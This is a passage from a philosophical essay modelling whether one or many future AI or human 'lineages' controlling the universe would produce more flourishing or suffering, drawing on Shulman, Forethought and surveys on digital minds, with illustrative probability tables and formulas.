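Evolved feelings are a poor guide to what a lineage could produce if it designed minds from scratch. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagined "hedonium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", its equivalent for pain. He asked whether a joule would produce as much pain in dolorium as pleasure in hedonium. His default answer was yes, because both need similar connections to consciousness, memory and decision-making.

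If Shulman is right, r, the empirical part of k, equals 1, and k depends only on the moral weight of suffering. But this applies only when both sides are equally optimised, and the nine good lineages may fall well short of their domains' potential.

The commenter Gwern doubted the symmetry, arguing that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states might be easier to reach than pleasant ones. Gwern added that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect locally, and that artificial minds need not link the two.

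In a 2017 reply, Knutsson doubts that the question has a clear meaning as long as pleasure and pain lack agreed units. He adds that dolorium might take fewer resources to develop even if it takes the same amount to run. That difference should matter less in a large domain, because a lineage can design a mind once and copy it many times.

He also points out that equal totals of pleasure and pain per joule don't imply equal peak intensities. Pleasure might be maximised by producing a great many mild pleasures, while pain might reach intensities that pleasure never does. The peaks matter to someone who believes in a threshold, though someone with a fixed exchange rate needs only the totals. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so that no experience is as far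 above contentment as agony is below it.

Symmetry makes 1 a reasonable starting point for r, but we know so little that a wide range around 1 is easier to justify. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, then k is also between 0.1 and 10 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. The ten-lineage world breaks even at k = 9, so even this person can't be sure it is better than nothing.

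### Whether competition raises the risk

Competition can put lineages that avoid causing suffering at a disadvantage. Sotala and Gloor borrow an example of this kind of trap from Scott Alexander. Almost everyone would gain if all countries halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to start. Similarly, if miserable workers were slightly more productive than contented ones, lineages that refused to use them would fall behind. Bostrom raises the possibility that anxious minds work best. The economist Robin Hanson expects software copies of human brains to work most of the time and be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor observe that his argument depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

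Decentralists reply that competition produced human kindness. Our ancestors competed fiercely, and those who could love their friends and get angry at cheats formed groups that beat isolated rivals. AI systems might develop recognisable versions of these values under similar conditions. They would need roughly equal power, gains from trade, and good memories of how others had behaved. It would also help if working out exactly when to betray a partner took too much computation, because a simple rule against betrayal would then be more useful.

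Critics answer that a system which cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does, and that recognisable values need not be good. They also point to how humans treat other animals, which have little power to resist us. Decentralists can accept some of this, because they only need to claim that competition sometimes produces good values.

The point about unequal power matters most for t. The victims in the tenth domain can't trade, retaliate or leave, so their lineage has none of the usual reasons to cooperate with them. Ten lineages could deal honestly with one another for a billion years while each mistreated its own workers.

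Competition should make deliberate cruelty rarer, though, because a lineage that uses resources on torture has less left for growth. One of Shulman's commenters made this argument about both dolorium and hedonium: among lineages competing to survive, selection will favour those that produce neither. So competition probably makes by-product suffering more likely and intended suffering less likely. Both effects fade once each lineage has a secure domain, because it can then use resources on torture or on painless workers without risking its survival.

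### What experts expect of digital minds

Every route except wildlife would probably depend on digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about them in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

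The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that they would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many respondents expected rapid growth afterwards. If the first digital mind came from machine learning and arrived by 2040, the median answer was that such minds could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Most also thought the public would underestimate that capacity, which makes neglect more likely.

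Caviola and Saad also asked whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative on balance ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median of 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About 20% expected a negative balance. Optimists thought designers might build minds to be happy, happy minds might work better, and digital minds could perhaps edit out their own distress. Pessimists mentioned painful training, dull work, a lack of legal protection, and users who don't believe the systems can feel.

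That 20% is the share of respondents who leaned towards a negative balance, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate of t. The question also concerned only the first decade of digital minds on Earth, when companies would probably produce most of them, and it asked about the net balance, which can be positive while billions of minds suffer. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, and they recommend also looking at a larger 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which has a more representative sample of AI researchers. In that survey, the median date by which AI systems would have an even chance of subjective experience was 2050, both among the researchers and among members of the American public.

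As of 2026, researchers have no agreed test for sentience in AI systems. They disagree about whether a computer could have experiences at all, and about how simple a process could be and still suffer. Some avoid the dispute by counting any system with traits that seem to call for moral concern, whether or not it is conscious. A careless lineage might create enormous numbers of victims without noticing if very simple processes can suffer, but it might never create many if suffering requires a mind with an elaborate model of itself.

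The question of whether computers can be conscious would have the same answer for every lineage. All ten lineages risk filling their domains with digital suffering if computers can be conscious, and none do if they can't. Adding more lineages therefore doesn't average out this part of the uncertainty.

### An illustrative range for t

The figures below are illustrations, and no survey or experiment supports them. They are based on the assumptions that lineages can create digital minds and that no lineage takes both routes. They exclude undisturbed wildlife because it would occupy so little of a domain.

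| Route | Chance per lineage | Suffering as a share of the maximum (q × e) | Expected loss per lineage, in domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | 0.09% to 9% | 0.001 | 0.0000009k to 0.00009k |
| Intended | 0.01% to 1% | 1 | 0.0001k to 0.01k |

Together these put t between one in a thousand and one in ten. The range is wide because nobody knows how many resources it would take to spare workers from suffering, or how often cruel people would end up in control of a lineage.

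Deliberate cruelty accounts for a tenth of the cases here but about 99% of the expected suffering. By-product suffering would contribute as much only if q × e were about a ninth, which would require a lineage to use much of its domain for workers in close to the worst possible state. For a domain completely filled with agony, like the tenth in the original case, only the lower row applies, and t is between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred.

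## One lineage or many when each keeps an equal share

Suppose someone can choose between one lineage that holds the whole reachable universe and a thousand lineages that each hold a thousandth of it. Each lineage has a 30% chance (p = 0.3) of making its domain flourish fully and a 1% chance (t = 0.01) of filling it with agony. Otherwise its domain is worth nothing. For now, the lineages' outcomes are independent.

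These numbers are only illustrations. The 1% is at the top of the range given earlier for deliberate cruelty, and the 30% may be too high. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and later raised his estimate to 5–10%.

Equal shares could last a very long time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets light-years away, while the defender could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

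### Why the number of lineages drops out

Let v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_N be the values of the N domains, each measured as if that domain were the whole universe. A flourishing domain scores 1, a domain of agony −k and any other domain 0. Since every domain is one Nth of the universe, the linear sum is

V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

Each domain has an expected score of p × 1 + t × (−k), or p − kt. Adding N of these and dividing by N gives

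E[V] = N(p − kt) / N = p − kt.

The number of lineages, N, cancels out, so one lineage and a thousand have the same expected value. This holds even when the lineages' outcomes are linked, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

With the illustrative numbers, the expected value is 0.29 if k is 1, 0.1 if k is 20, zero if k is 30 and −0.7 if k is 100. Someone with a k of 1 thinks this future well worth having, and someone with a k of 100 would prefer an empty universe. But neither has any reason to prefer one lineage to a thousand, or a thousand to one. A thousand lineages bring a thousand times as many chances of success and of disaster, but each success or disaster counts for a thousandth as much.

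The number of lineages does change the spread of outcomes. With one lineage, the universe flourishes completely, fills with agony or produces nothing of value. With a thousand, about 300 domains flourish and about ten are in agony. If k is 1, the total value is then within 0.03 of 0.29 about 95% of the time. Similarly, in Forethought's model of moral diversity, once there are enough powerholders, adding more reduces the variance without changing the expected value.

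Minimising the chance that the future as a whole turns out worse than nothing ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. If k is 20 and there is only one lineage, the total is −20 when it goes wrong. With a thousand lineages, a bad outcome might be 300 flourishing domains and 17 in agony, for a total of −0.04. The chance of a total below zero is 1% with one lineage, about 10% with ten, roughly a quarter with a hundred and about 7% with a thousand. It rises at first because a single domain of agony among ten outweighs the other nine even if they all flourish. It falls later because the proportions settle near their averages, and among a thousand domains, 300 flourishing outweigh ten in agony.

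### Rules that break the tie

The chance that at least one domain fills with agony is

1 − (1 − t)^N.

If each lineage independently has a 1% chance (t) of creating vast suffering in its domain, the chance that at least one does so is 1% with one lineage, 63% with a hundred and over 99.9% with a thousand. This increase matters a great deal under rules that give a small domain of agony more than its proportional weight, but not under a linear sum, because the domains shrink as fast as their number grows.

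The table gives expected scores for k = 1. Scores for the two bounded rules are calculated assuming a single domain is enough to reach the ceiling or the floor, even when it is a thousandth of the universe.

| Rule | 1 lineage | 10 lineages | 100 lineages | 1,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Joint bounded aggregation | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate bounded aggregation | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
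| Best domain | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst domain | 0.29 | −0.10 | −0.63 | −1.00 |

All the rules give the same result for a single lineage, because there is only one domain and nothing to combine, but they give completely different results for a thousand lineages.

Under joint aggregation, goods and bads cancel before the ceiling applies, so any surplus of good is enough for a full score. A thousand lineages almost certainly produce a surplus if k is 1. If k is 100, the ten or so domains of agony outweigh the 300 good ones, and the score falls close to the floor of −1. The single lineage still scores 0.29, because the floor limits how much its 1% chance of agony can count. Someone who aggregates jointly therefore prefers many lineages if her k is well below 30 and a single lineage if it is well above 30.

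Separate aggregation has the most surprising result. One flourishing domain takes the goods to their ceiling and one domain of agony takes the bads to their floor, so the expected score is the chance of at least one flourishing domain minus the chance of at least one in agony:

(1 − 0.7^N) − (1 − 0.99^N) = 0.99^N − 0.7^N.

This peaks at ten lineages. Up to that point, a new lineage may well be the first to flourish. Beyond ten, at least one domain is almost certainly flourishing already, so a new lineage mostly adds another chance of agony. Forethought finds a peak for much the same reason when it adds destroyers to its model.

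But the score of zero for a thousand lineages depends on a floor very close to zero. If a utopia around one star is halfway to the ceiling, and the floor is just as close to zero, then a thousandth of the universe, or about 10¹⁹ stars, is easily enough to reach either. The curve used earlier is much gentler and reaches its halfway point at a hundredth of the universe's resources. On that curve, ten domains of agony in a thousand go only about halfway to the floor. The thousand-lineage future then scores about 0.48 under separate aggregation and 0.97 under joint aggregation, and it ranks above a single lineage under both. Someone who aggregates separately therefore can't choose between one lineage and a thousand until she decides how quickly value approaches its limits.

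If there is a ceiling on goodness but no floor on badness, many lineages are better than one. The expected badness is the same however many there are, but more lineages make it more likely that some domain flourishes and brings goodness to its ceiling. This is a strange recommendation, though, because the expected value is terrible either way, and someone with this view would much rather have no lineages at all. Forethought points out that if a utopia in our solar system is already close to the ceiling, a universe entirely devoted to agony could be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. If the ceiling is 1, a 1% chance of agony then has an expected value of about −10²⁰, while having many lineages adds at most 0.7.

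To support the idea that there is no limit to how bad things can be, Forethought imagines a hell that fills the solar system and a machine that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times as big. If a hell ten times as big is ten times as bad, the machine is worth using only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10%. This threshold seems roughly right, but few people would make the same judgement about a utopia ten times as big.

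### How lexical views split

A lexical view ranks finished worlds, but someone choosing how many lineages to found doesn't know which world will result. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that when such a view is applied to uncertain outcomes, it may become irrelevant to decisions, demand absurdly much or lead to paradoxes. Lexical views can be extended to uncertain outcomes in several ways, and these give different answers about how many lineages to found.

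One way is to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, treats expected amounts as a key measure, though not the only one. He imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, and helping a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number of beings who can suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so this approach favours the smaller beings. Rounding each probability to zero or one would instead favour the larger ones. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) similarly argues that moral absolutists can answer objections about risk using orthodox expected utility theory.

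On this version, the expected share of the universe in agony is 1% for any number of lineages. Expected flourishing is also the same, so it can't break the tie. A lexical thinker who minimises expected suffering is therefore as indifferent to the number of lineages as a symmetric utilitarian is.

However, the smallest rise in t would end her indifference, because no gain in happiness could outweigh it. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, rules out this kind of priority. If flourishing is better than emptiness and emptiness is better than agony, continuity requires that some gamble between flourishing and agony be exactly as good as emptiness. On a lexical view there is no such gamble, because even the slightest chance of agony makes a gamble worse than emptiness.

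Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines attempts to model caution about catastrophes with utilities of this kind, which satisfy every axiom except continuity. He argues that any such model permits cyclical choices, leads to paralysis, or lets the smallest possible difference in value have extreme implications.

Someone else with a lexical view might think that one domain of agony spoils the future, and so want to minimise the chance of any such domain. She would choose the single lineage, with its 1% chance, over a thousand lineages that are almost certain to produce at least one. But she ignores how much agony there is, so she would accept a 1% chance of agony across the entire universe to avoid the certainty of agony in a trillionth of it. That is hard to reconcile with the lexical view itself, which ranks a world with less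 extreme suffering above a world with more.

A third lexical thinker might care most about avoiding the largest disaster. With one lineage, there is a 1% chance that agony fills the whole universe. With a thousand independent lineages, that chance is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to matter, and even the chance that 3% or more of the universe is in agony is below one in a million. She would therefore choose the thousand, even though some of them will almost certainly create agony.

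Her attitude resembles what researchers on public safety call catastrophe aversion. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, compare two distributions of deaths, d and d′, with the same expected number. They call d more catastrophic than d′ if

E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f.

A function is concave if it bends downwards, so each further death lowers it by at least as much as the one before. If we apply this definition to the share of the universe in agony, a single lineage is more catastrophic than a thousand independent ones.

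*Equity and Public Risk* tested people's attitudes with a similar choice, between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of the N people. Both options have an expected toll of one death. In a population of a hundred, independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that more than one person does. A majority of the participants showed catastrophe aversion, which favours the certain death. But later experiments on the whole give more evidence against this aversion than for it, and Bernard and colleagues say it isn't obvious that society should be catastrophe averse.

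### When central design changes the odds

So far, the single lineage has had the same p and t as each of the thousand. A single project might behave differently. Suppose that careful central design cuts t to 0.001, but the same caution also cuts p to 0.2. On a linear view, the singleton is better when

0.2 − 0.001k > 0.3 − 0.01k,

which requires 0.009k > 0.1, or k above about 11.

| k | Singleton | A thousand lineages |
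|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.195 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 200 | 0 | −1.70 |

Symmetric and negative-leaning views now disagree about which future to choose, as well as about how good the future is. Someone with a k of 5 prefers the thousand lineages, because choosing the singleton gives up too much flourishing. Someone with a k of 20 thinks both futures are better than an empty universe but prefers the singleton. Someone with a k of 100 thinks the singleton is better than an empty universe but the thousand lineages are worse. A lexical thinker who minimises expected suffering also chooses the singleton, and would even if its p were zero.

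In general, the break-even k is the loss in p divided by the reduction in t. If central design cut t only to 0.005, k would have to exceed 20 to favor a singleton. The break-even k also rises if everyone becomes less likely to create agony. DiGiovanni suggests promoting moral norms against taking risks of large-scale suffering. If such norms reduced t tenfold for both the singleton and the thousand lineages, k would have to exceed about 111 to favor a singleton.

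An example from Forethought has the same structure. The world's governments could form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk that terrorists wipe out humanity from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. The future's expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, so it would be better not to form one. But suppose the 1% risk was of a universe full of agony, with value −k, instead of extinction. The expected value without the world government would then be 0.99 − 0.01k, and forming one would be better if k were above 4.

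We have some reasons to expect a singleton to have a lower p. Forethought argues that a dictator may end up surrounded by flatterers who depend on him and won't argue forcefully for other values. A group of equals who disagree might reflect better, and most of this benefit would come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. But the benefit depends on the equals talking to one another, and lineages in distant domains may not.

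The singleton's lower t is the more doubtful assumption. Forethought notes that many ways of concentrating power select for bad leaders, though a single design is easier to inspect than a thousand. With t at 2% and p still at 0.2, the singleton would be worse than the thousand lineages for every k. Forethought also observes that a stable dictatorship could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. Anyone who argues for central control because it prevents suffering therefore needs a reason to trust the people in control.

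Another common argument against concentrated power, made by Forethought, is that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. That is true, but it doesn't lower the expected value when shares are equal and there is no trade, because a singleton with the correct view improves the whole universe, while one lineage among a thousand improves only its own thousandth. It matters more that some lineage holds the correct view if that lineage can gain control of more than its original share.

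### When lineages have similar values

A thousand lineages may be much less varied than we would expect from their number. Forethought assumes in its models that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people, but says they would probably be much more alike. If a small group seizes power, its members may be close colleagues from the same AI company.

Suppose a thousand lineages descend from ten independent designs, a hundred from each, and every lineage with the same design turns out the same way. The expected value is still p − kt. But the chance that any domain fills with agony is about 10%, compared with almost 100% for a thousand independent lineages, and if it happens, agony fills at least a hundred domains. The scores are then the same as those for ten lineages in the earlier table. So for the rules that break the tie, N is the number of independent designs.

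Bernard and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two people who each face some risk of death. If each person's own risk stays fixed, a higher correlation between the two risks always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. In one of their examples, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and the other a 1/4 chance, so the expected number of deaths is 0.75 whatever the correlation. If the risks are independent, the probability that both die is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 if the second person dies only when the first does, and falls to zero if they never die together. With more than two people, the correlation between each pair is no longer enough to determine the distribution.

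Lexical thinkers with different aims should disagree about whether correlation between lineages is good. Someone who minimises the chance of any suffering domain should prefer similar lineages, because their failures overlap. That overlap makes similar lineages worse for someone who wants to avoid the largest disaster. Suppose there is an even chance that all thousand lineages share one fate and an even chance that they are independent. The risk of agony across the whole universe is then 0.5%, half the singleton's risk, and the chance of at least one suffering domain is about 50%.

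Lineages that start out alike might still drift apart. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and advanced AI would let them do vastly more and change their own natures as they do. But an AI lineage that protects its current goals may not reflect in this way at all. A thousand copies of the same system could then keep the same values in every domain, including any flaw that leads to agony.

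## One lineage or many when ambitious lineages buy most of the resources

Lineages that start with equal shares may not keep them. Some would be happy with one beautiful galaxy and have little use for a billion more, while others would always want more space, so the satisfied lineages have a good reason to sell to the others. Once they do, N no longer cancels out of the expected value, because a lineage with rare values can end up with far more than it started with.

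### The auction of distant space

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought models this with three types of powerholder, meaning anyone who controls a share of the future's resources.

- *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings.
- *Rivals* also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for a purpose that leaves no room for the bodhisattvas' plans, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
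- *Easygoers* have preferences that a modest amount of space can satisfy. They might want a pleasant utopia in the Milky Way and not care much what happens elsewhere.

The model supposes that an auction of space follows a period of explosive AI progress. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves a fraction

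B / (R + B)

of its potential value.

Suppose 10,000 lineages have equal wealth, and one is a bodhisattva, one is a rival and the rest are easygoers. The bodhisattva starts with 0.01% of the wealth and ends up with half of distant space. If nobody had sold anything, it could have improved only 0.01% of the universe.

The formula leaves out the easygoers' own galaxies, but this omission makes almost no difference if value is linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even a perfect Milky Way adds only one part in 20 billion.

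Let p be the chance that a lineage is a bodhisattva and q now be the chance that it is a rival. With only a few lineages, there is probably no bodhisattva, and each new lineage is another chance to get one. Once there are enough lineages that at least one bodhisattva or rival is almost certain, the expected value levels off at p/(p + q), which is a half if p and q are both one in 10,000. More lineages then only reduce the spread of outcomes, as with equal shares.

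### How many powerholders Forethought recommends

The point at which the value levels off depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, which Forethought estimates by multiplying three guesses about people alive today. It guesses that between 0.1% and 50% are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it. Of these, 10% to 50% would reflect on their values in the right way, and of those, 1% to 100% would start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four.

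Rivals may be about as rare as bodhisattvas, because the two share some unusual traits. Both care about distant galaxies and the far future, and both can always find a use for more resources. If one is at most about a thousand times as common as the other, Forethought expects the value to grow with the logarithm of the number of powerholders, up to about 10⁵ or 10⁶ of them, and then level off.

The growth is logarithmic because nobody knows p. A thousand lineages almost certainly include a bodhisattva if p is one in a hundred, but probably don't if p is one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N makes success likely for values of p that are ten times smaller, so it adds roughly the same amount. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the growth stops earlier, when N reaches about 1/q.

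Forethought gives two other reasons to want more than a few hundred powerholders. First, large groups can strike bargains to fund things that everybody values a little, and Forethought expects this to favour larger numbers up to about a million. Second, someone with rare values might develop them into an argument that convinces the rest. For example, most people might care only about conscious experience and have overlooked some other kind of good. But a "superreflector", who has AI systems search through every known value system and millions of new ones, would probably find the same insight. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do this, so the second reason gives little support for going above 10,000.

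Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is 10⁴ to 10⁶, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. Its overall best guess is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. These figures are very uncertain, since the estimate of p alone spans a factor of 250,000. The more robust finding is that going from one powerholder to thousands could matter much more than going from millions to billions.

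### What destroyers do to the model

Forethought also adds destroyers, any one of which brings the total value to zero. A destroyer might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would wreck everything it reached, or start a race through space that burns up most of the resources. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single actor could do this. It would most plausibly happen in secret, far from everyone else. The other powerholders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable promise not to do it.

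As a "wild guess", Forethought puts the destroyer rate between one in 10⁴ and one in 10⁸. On that guess, adding powerholders is worthwhile only up to a total of about 10⁴. With few powerholders, there is usually no bodhisattva, so a destroyer has little to ruin. Once a bodhisattva is likely, each new powerholder puts existing value at risk.

The same thing happens with fixed rates. If each lineage has a chance d of being a destroyer, the expected value is

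[(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N] × p/(p + q).

The term in square brackets is the chance that there is no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. With p and q each at one in 10,000 and d at one in a million, the value peaks at about 0.48 when there are around 26,500 lineages. It falls to 0.18 with a million lineages and to almost nothing with ten million.

### Adding lineages that create suffering

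Forethought's model includes rivals who waste space and destroyers who ruin everyone's space, but no actor who creates suffering only in its own share. The extension below adds such an actor. Neither the extension nor its results come from Forethought's essay.

Let t be the chance that a lineage is an ambitious suffering-producing lineage, meaning that it buys as much distant space as it can and fills it with agony. This is narrower than the earlier t. A cruel lineage that is satisfied with a single galaxy counts as an easygoer here, because on a linear view one galaxy in 20 billion barely changes the total. If S lineages of the ambitious kind take part in the auction, the future is worth

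(B − kS) / (B + R + S),

or zero if nobody wants distant space. The expected value takes four steps.

1. Let s now be p + q + t, the chance that a lineage is ambitious in any of the three ways. The chance that at least one of the N lineages is ambitious is then 1 − (1 − s)^N.
2. Suppose M lineages turn out to be ambitious. Each gets 1/M of distant space. Each has a p/s chance of being a bodhisattva and a t/s chance of being a suffering-producing lineage.
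3. The expected contribution of each is therefore (1/M) × (p − kt)/s. Adding up M of these gives (p − kt)/s, whatever M is.
4. Multiply this by the chance that at least one lineage is ambitious:

E[V] = [1 − (1 − s)^N] × (p − kt)/s.

N appears only in the square bracket, which is always positive and grows towards 1 as N increases. More lineages therefore make the result larger in magnitude without changing its sign. The sign depends on how k compares with p/t, so someone should want more lineages if their k is below p/t and fewer if it is above.

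Suppose p and q are both one in 10,000 and t is one in a million, so that the break-even k is 100.

| k | 1 lineage | 1,000 lineages | 10,000 lineages | 100,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.0009 | −0.82 | −3.9 | −4.5 |

When every lineage kept an equal share, none of these people had a reason to care how many lineages there were. With an auction, someone with a k of 10 thinks 10,000 lineages are more than 4,000 times as good as one, and someone with a k of 1,000 thinks 10,000 are more than 4,000 times as bad as one. This is because the auction gives rare, ambitious values a much larger share of the universe, whether those values are wonderful or terrible.

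The averages in the table don't show how lopsided the risk is. With 10,000 lineages, there is a 99% chance that none is an ambitious suffering-producing lineage. But if there is one, on average it has only two ambitious competitors and buys about 43% of distant space. The person with a k of 10 is accepting a 1% chance of agony across more than eight billion galaxies.

For someone with a lexical view, every finite p/t is too low. If she minimises expected suffering, she would be indifferent to the number of lineages, N, under equal shares. After an auction, the expected share of the universe in agony rises with N, from one in a million with a single lineage to about one in 200 with 100,000, so she should want as few lineages as possible.

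A lexical thinker who most wants to avoid agony across all of distant space would accept either a single lineage or a very large number, but would try to avoid the thousands in between. Agony on that scale happens only if all the ambitious lineages produce suffering. The probability of that is one in a million with one lineage, about one in 545 with 5,000, and one in five billion with 100,000.

### How large p/t might be

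Forethought's range for p allows almost any answer when combined with the earlier, purely illustrative range for deliberate cruelty (t), which runs from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred. If every cruel lineage is ambitious, the break-even k is 2,500 when p is one in four and t is one in 10,000, but 0.0001 when p is one in a million and t is one in a hundred. In the second case, even someone who thinks suffering hardly matters should want fewer lineages.

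The ratio may be less uncertain than this suggests, because few people will devote nearly everything they own to one cause, which limits the number of ambitious torturers as well as bodhisattvas. But a bodhisattva also needs the right intuitions and the right way of reflecting, and on Forethought's guesses only 0.1% to 50% of committed people would have both. In this model, a committed torturer needs only to want agony and be able to pay for space. The hope for a high p/t therefore depends mostly on how much more common benevolence is than cruelty among single-minded people.

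### Why destroyers produce an optimum and suffering-producing lineages don't

One destroyer is enough to ruin everything, so the danger from destroyers keeps growing with N. But a suffering-producing lineage has to buy its space, bidding against the bodhisattvas and rivals. With the rates above, the expected share of distant space held by such lineages is about 1/200 once N is large, and it stays there as N increases from 100,000 to ten million. For someone with a k of 1, the future with ten million lineages is still worth 0.49. If destroyers occurred at the same rate of one in a million, almost none of that value would be left.

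Both kinds of bad lineage can exist at once. With a destroyer rate of d, the expected value becomes

[(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − s)^N] × (p − kt)/s.

The sign still depends only on k and p/t. Someone whose k is below p/t again wants an intermediate number of lineages. Someone whose k is above p/t finds that number the worst, because suffering-producing lineages are then likely enough to matter while destroyers are still too rare to end the suffering. They would prefer a single lineage, or so many that a destroyer is almost certain. This is an ugly conclusion, but anyone who thinks a future is worse than nothing has to count its disappearance as an improvement in value, whatever they think of the act of destroying it.

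### When the rates are uncertain

If the rates are known, as assumed so far, nobody with a linear view should want an intermediate number of lineages unless there are destroyers. Uncertainty about the rates can change that.

Suppose Dina has a k of 10 and is sure that t is one in a million. She thinks bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, and gives equal odds to the rate of each being one in a thousand or one in a million. If the rate is one in a thousand, p/t is 1,000 and she should want many lineages. If it is one in a million, p/t is 1 and she should want few.

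| Lineages | If p = q = one in 1,000 | If p = q = one in a million | Dina's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2,300 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 | −0.78 | −0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | −2.85 | −1.18 |

Dina's best number of lineages is about 2,300. That many gives her nearly all the gain available if bodhisattvas are fairly common. Adding more mostly helps if bodhisattvas are very rare, but in that case suffering-producing lineages are just as common as bodhisattvas. Her optimum has the same shape as the one that destroyers produce, even though no lineage in her example can harm another's domain.

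Dina also can't avoid the problem by averaging the rates and then applying the p/t rule. Her average p is about one in 2,000, which gives a break-even k of about 500. That is correct for a single lineage, but with tens of millions of lineages she has to average the shares that each type ends up holding, and the break-even k is only about 2.5. Anyone in her position with a k between 1 and about 500 should want some diversity, but not an unlimited amount.

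The peak appears because ambitious lineages are common only in the favourable possibility. If they were common only in the unfavourable one, the average could fall first and then rise. So a moderate amount of diversity may not always be a sensible compromise between people who disagree about k.

### Unequal wealth

The formula assumes that ambitious lineages are equally rich, but each type's expected share stays the same even if some lineages are much richer than others for reasons unrelated to their values.

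It does matter if wealth goes with particular values. Suppose suffering-producing lineages are ten times as rich as the other ambitious ones. This makes little difference when there are few lineages, because an ambitious lineage usually has no competitors and can buy all of distant space. With very many lineages, the suffering-producing ones can expect to buy nearly ten times as much as they would if wealth were equal, and the break-even k falls from 100 to 10. For someone with a k of 50, a thousand lineages are worth about 0.04 and several million about −1.9, so she also wants a limited number.

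Cruel people may be unusually good at gaining power, which is a reason to expect such a link. On the other hand, Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise* that altruists may save more than other people because they want to help people in the future, and patient savers gradually come to own a larger share of everything. But a selfish or cruel lineage would save too if it cared as much about its distant future as about today. Saving also takes time to change who owns what, so if the auction happens soon after the first powerful AI systems appear, whoever is already rich will buy most of the resources.

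One lineage might be so far ahead that competition hardly matters. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that an actor who starts with more than half of all resources, and doesn't trade, would hold a growing fraction of world output. If such a lineage is ambitious, 9,999 poorer competitors offer little protection against its values.

### Lineages that share a design

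N again counts independent designs, so 10,000 lineages that come from only ten designs count as ten. The expected value is then about 0.001 instead of 0.43 for someone with a k of 1, and −0.009 instead of −3.9 for someone with a k of 1,000. Copying a few designs therefore removes most of the expected benefit of diversity and most of the expected harm.

The rates may also be wrong for AI lineages, because Forethought estimated them for people. Very few people want a billion galaxies, but an AI system might easily end up with a goal it can always advance further with more resources. A population of such systems would contain many more rivals, and possibly no easygoers.

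### If most lineages want distant space

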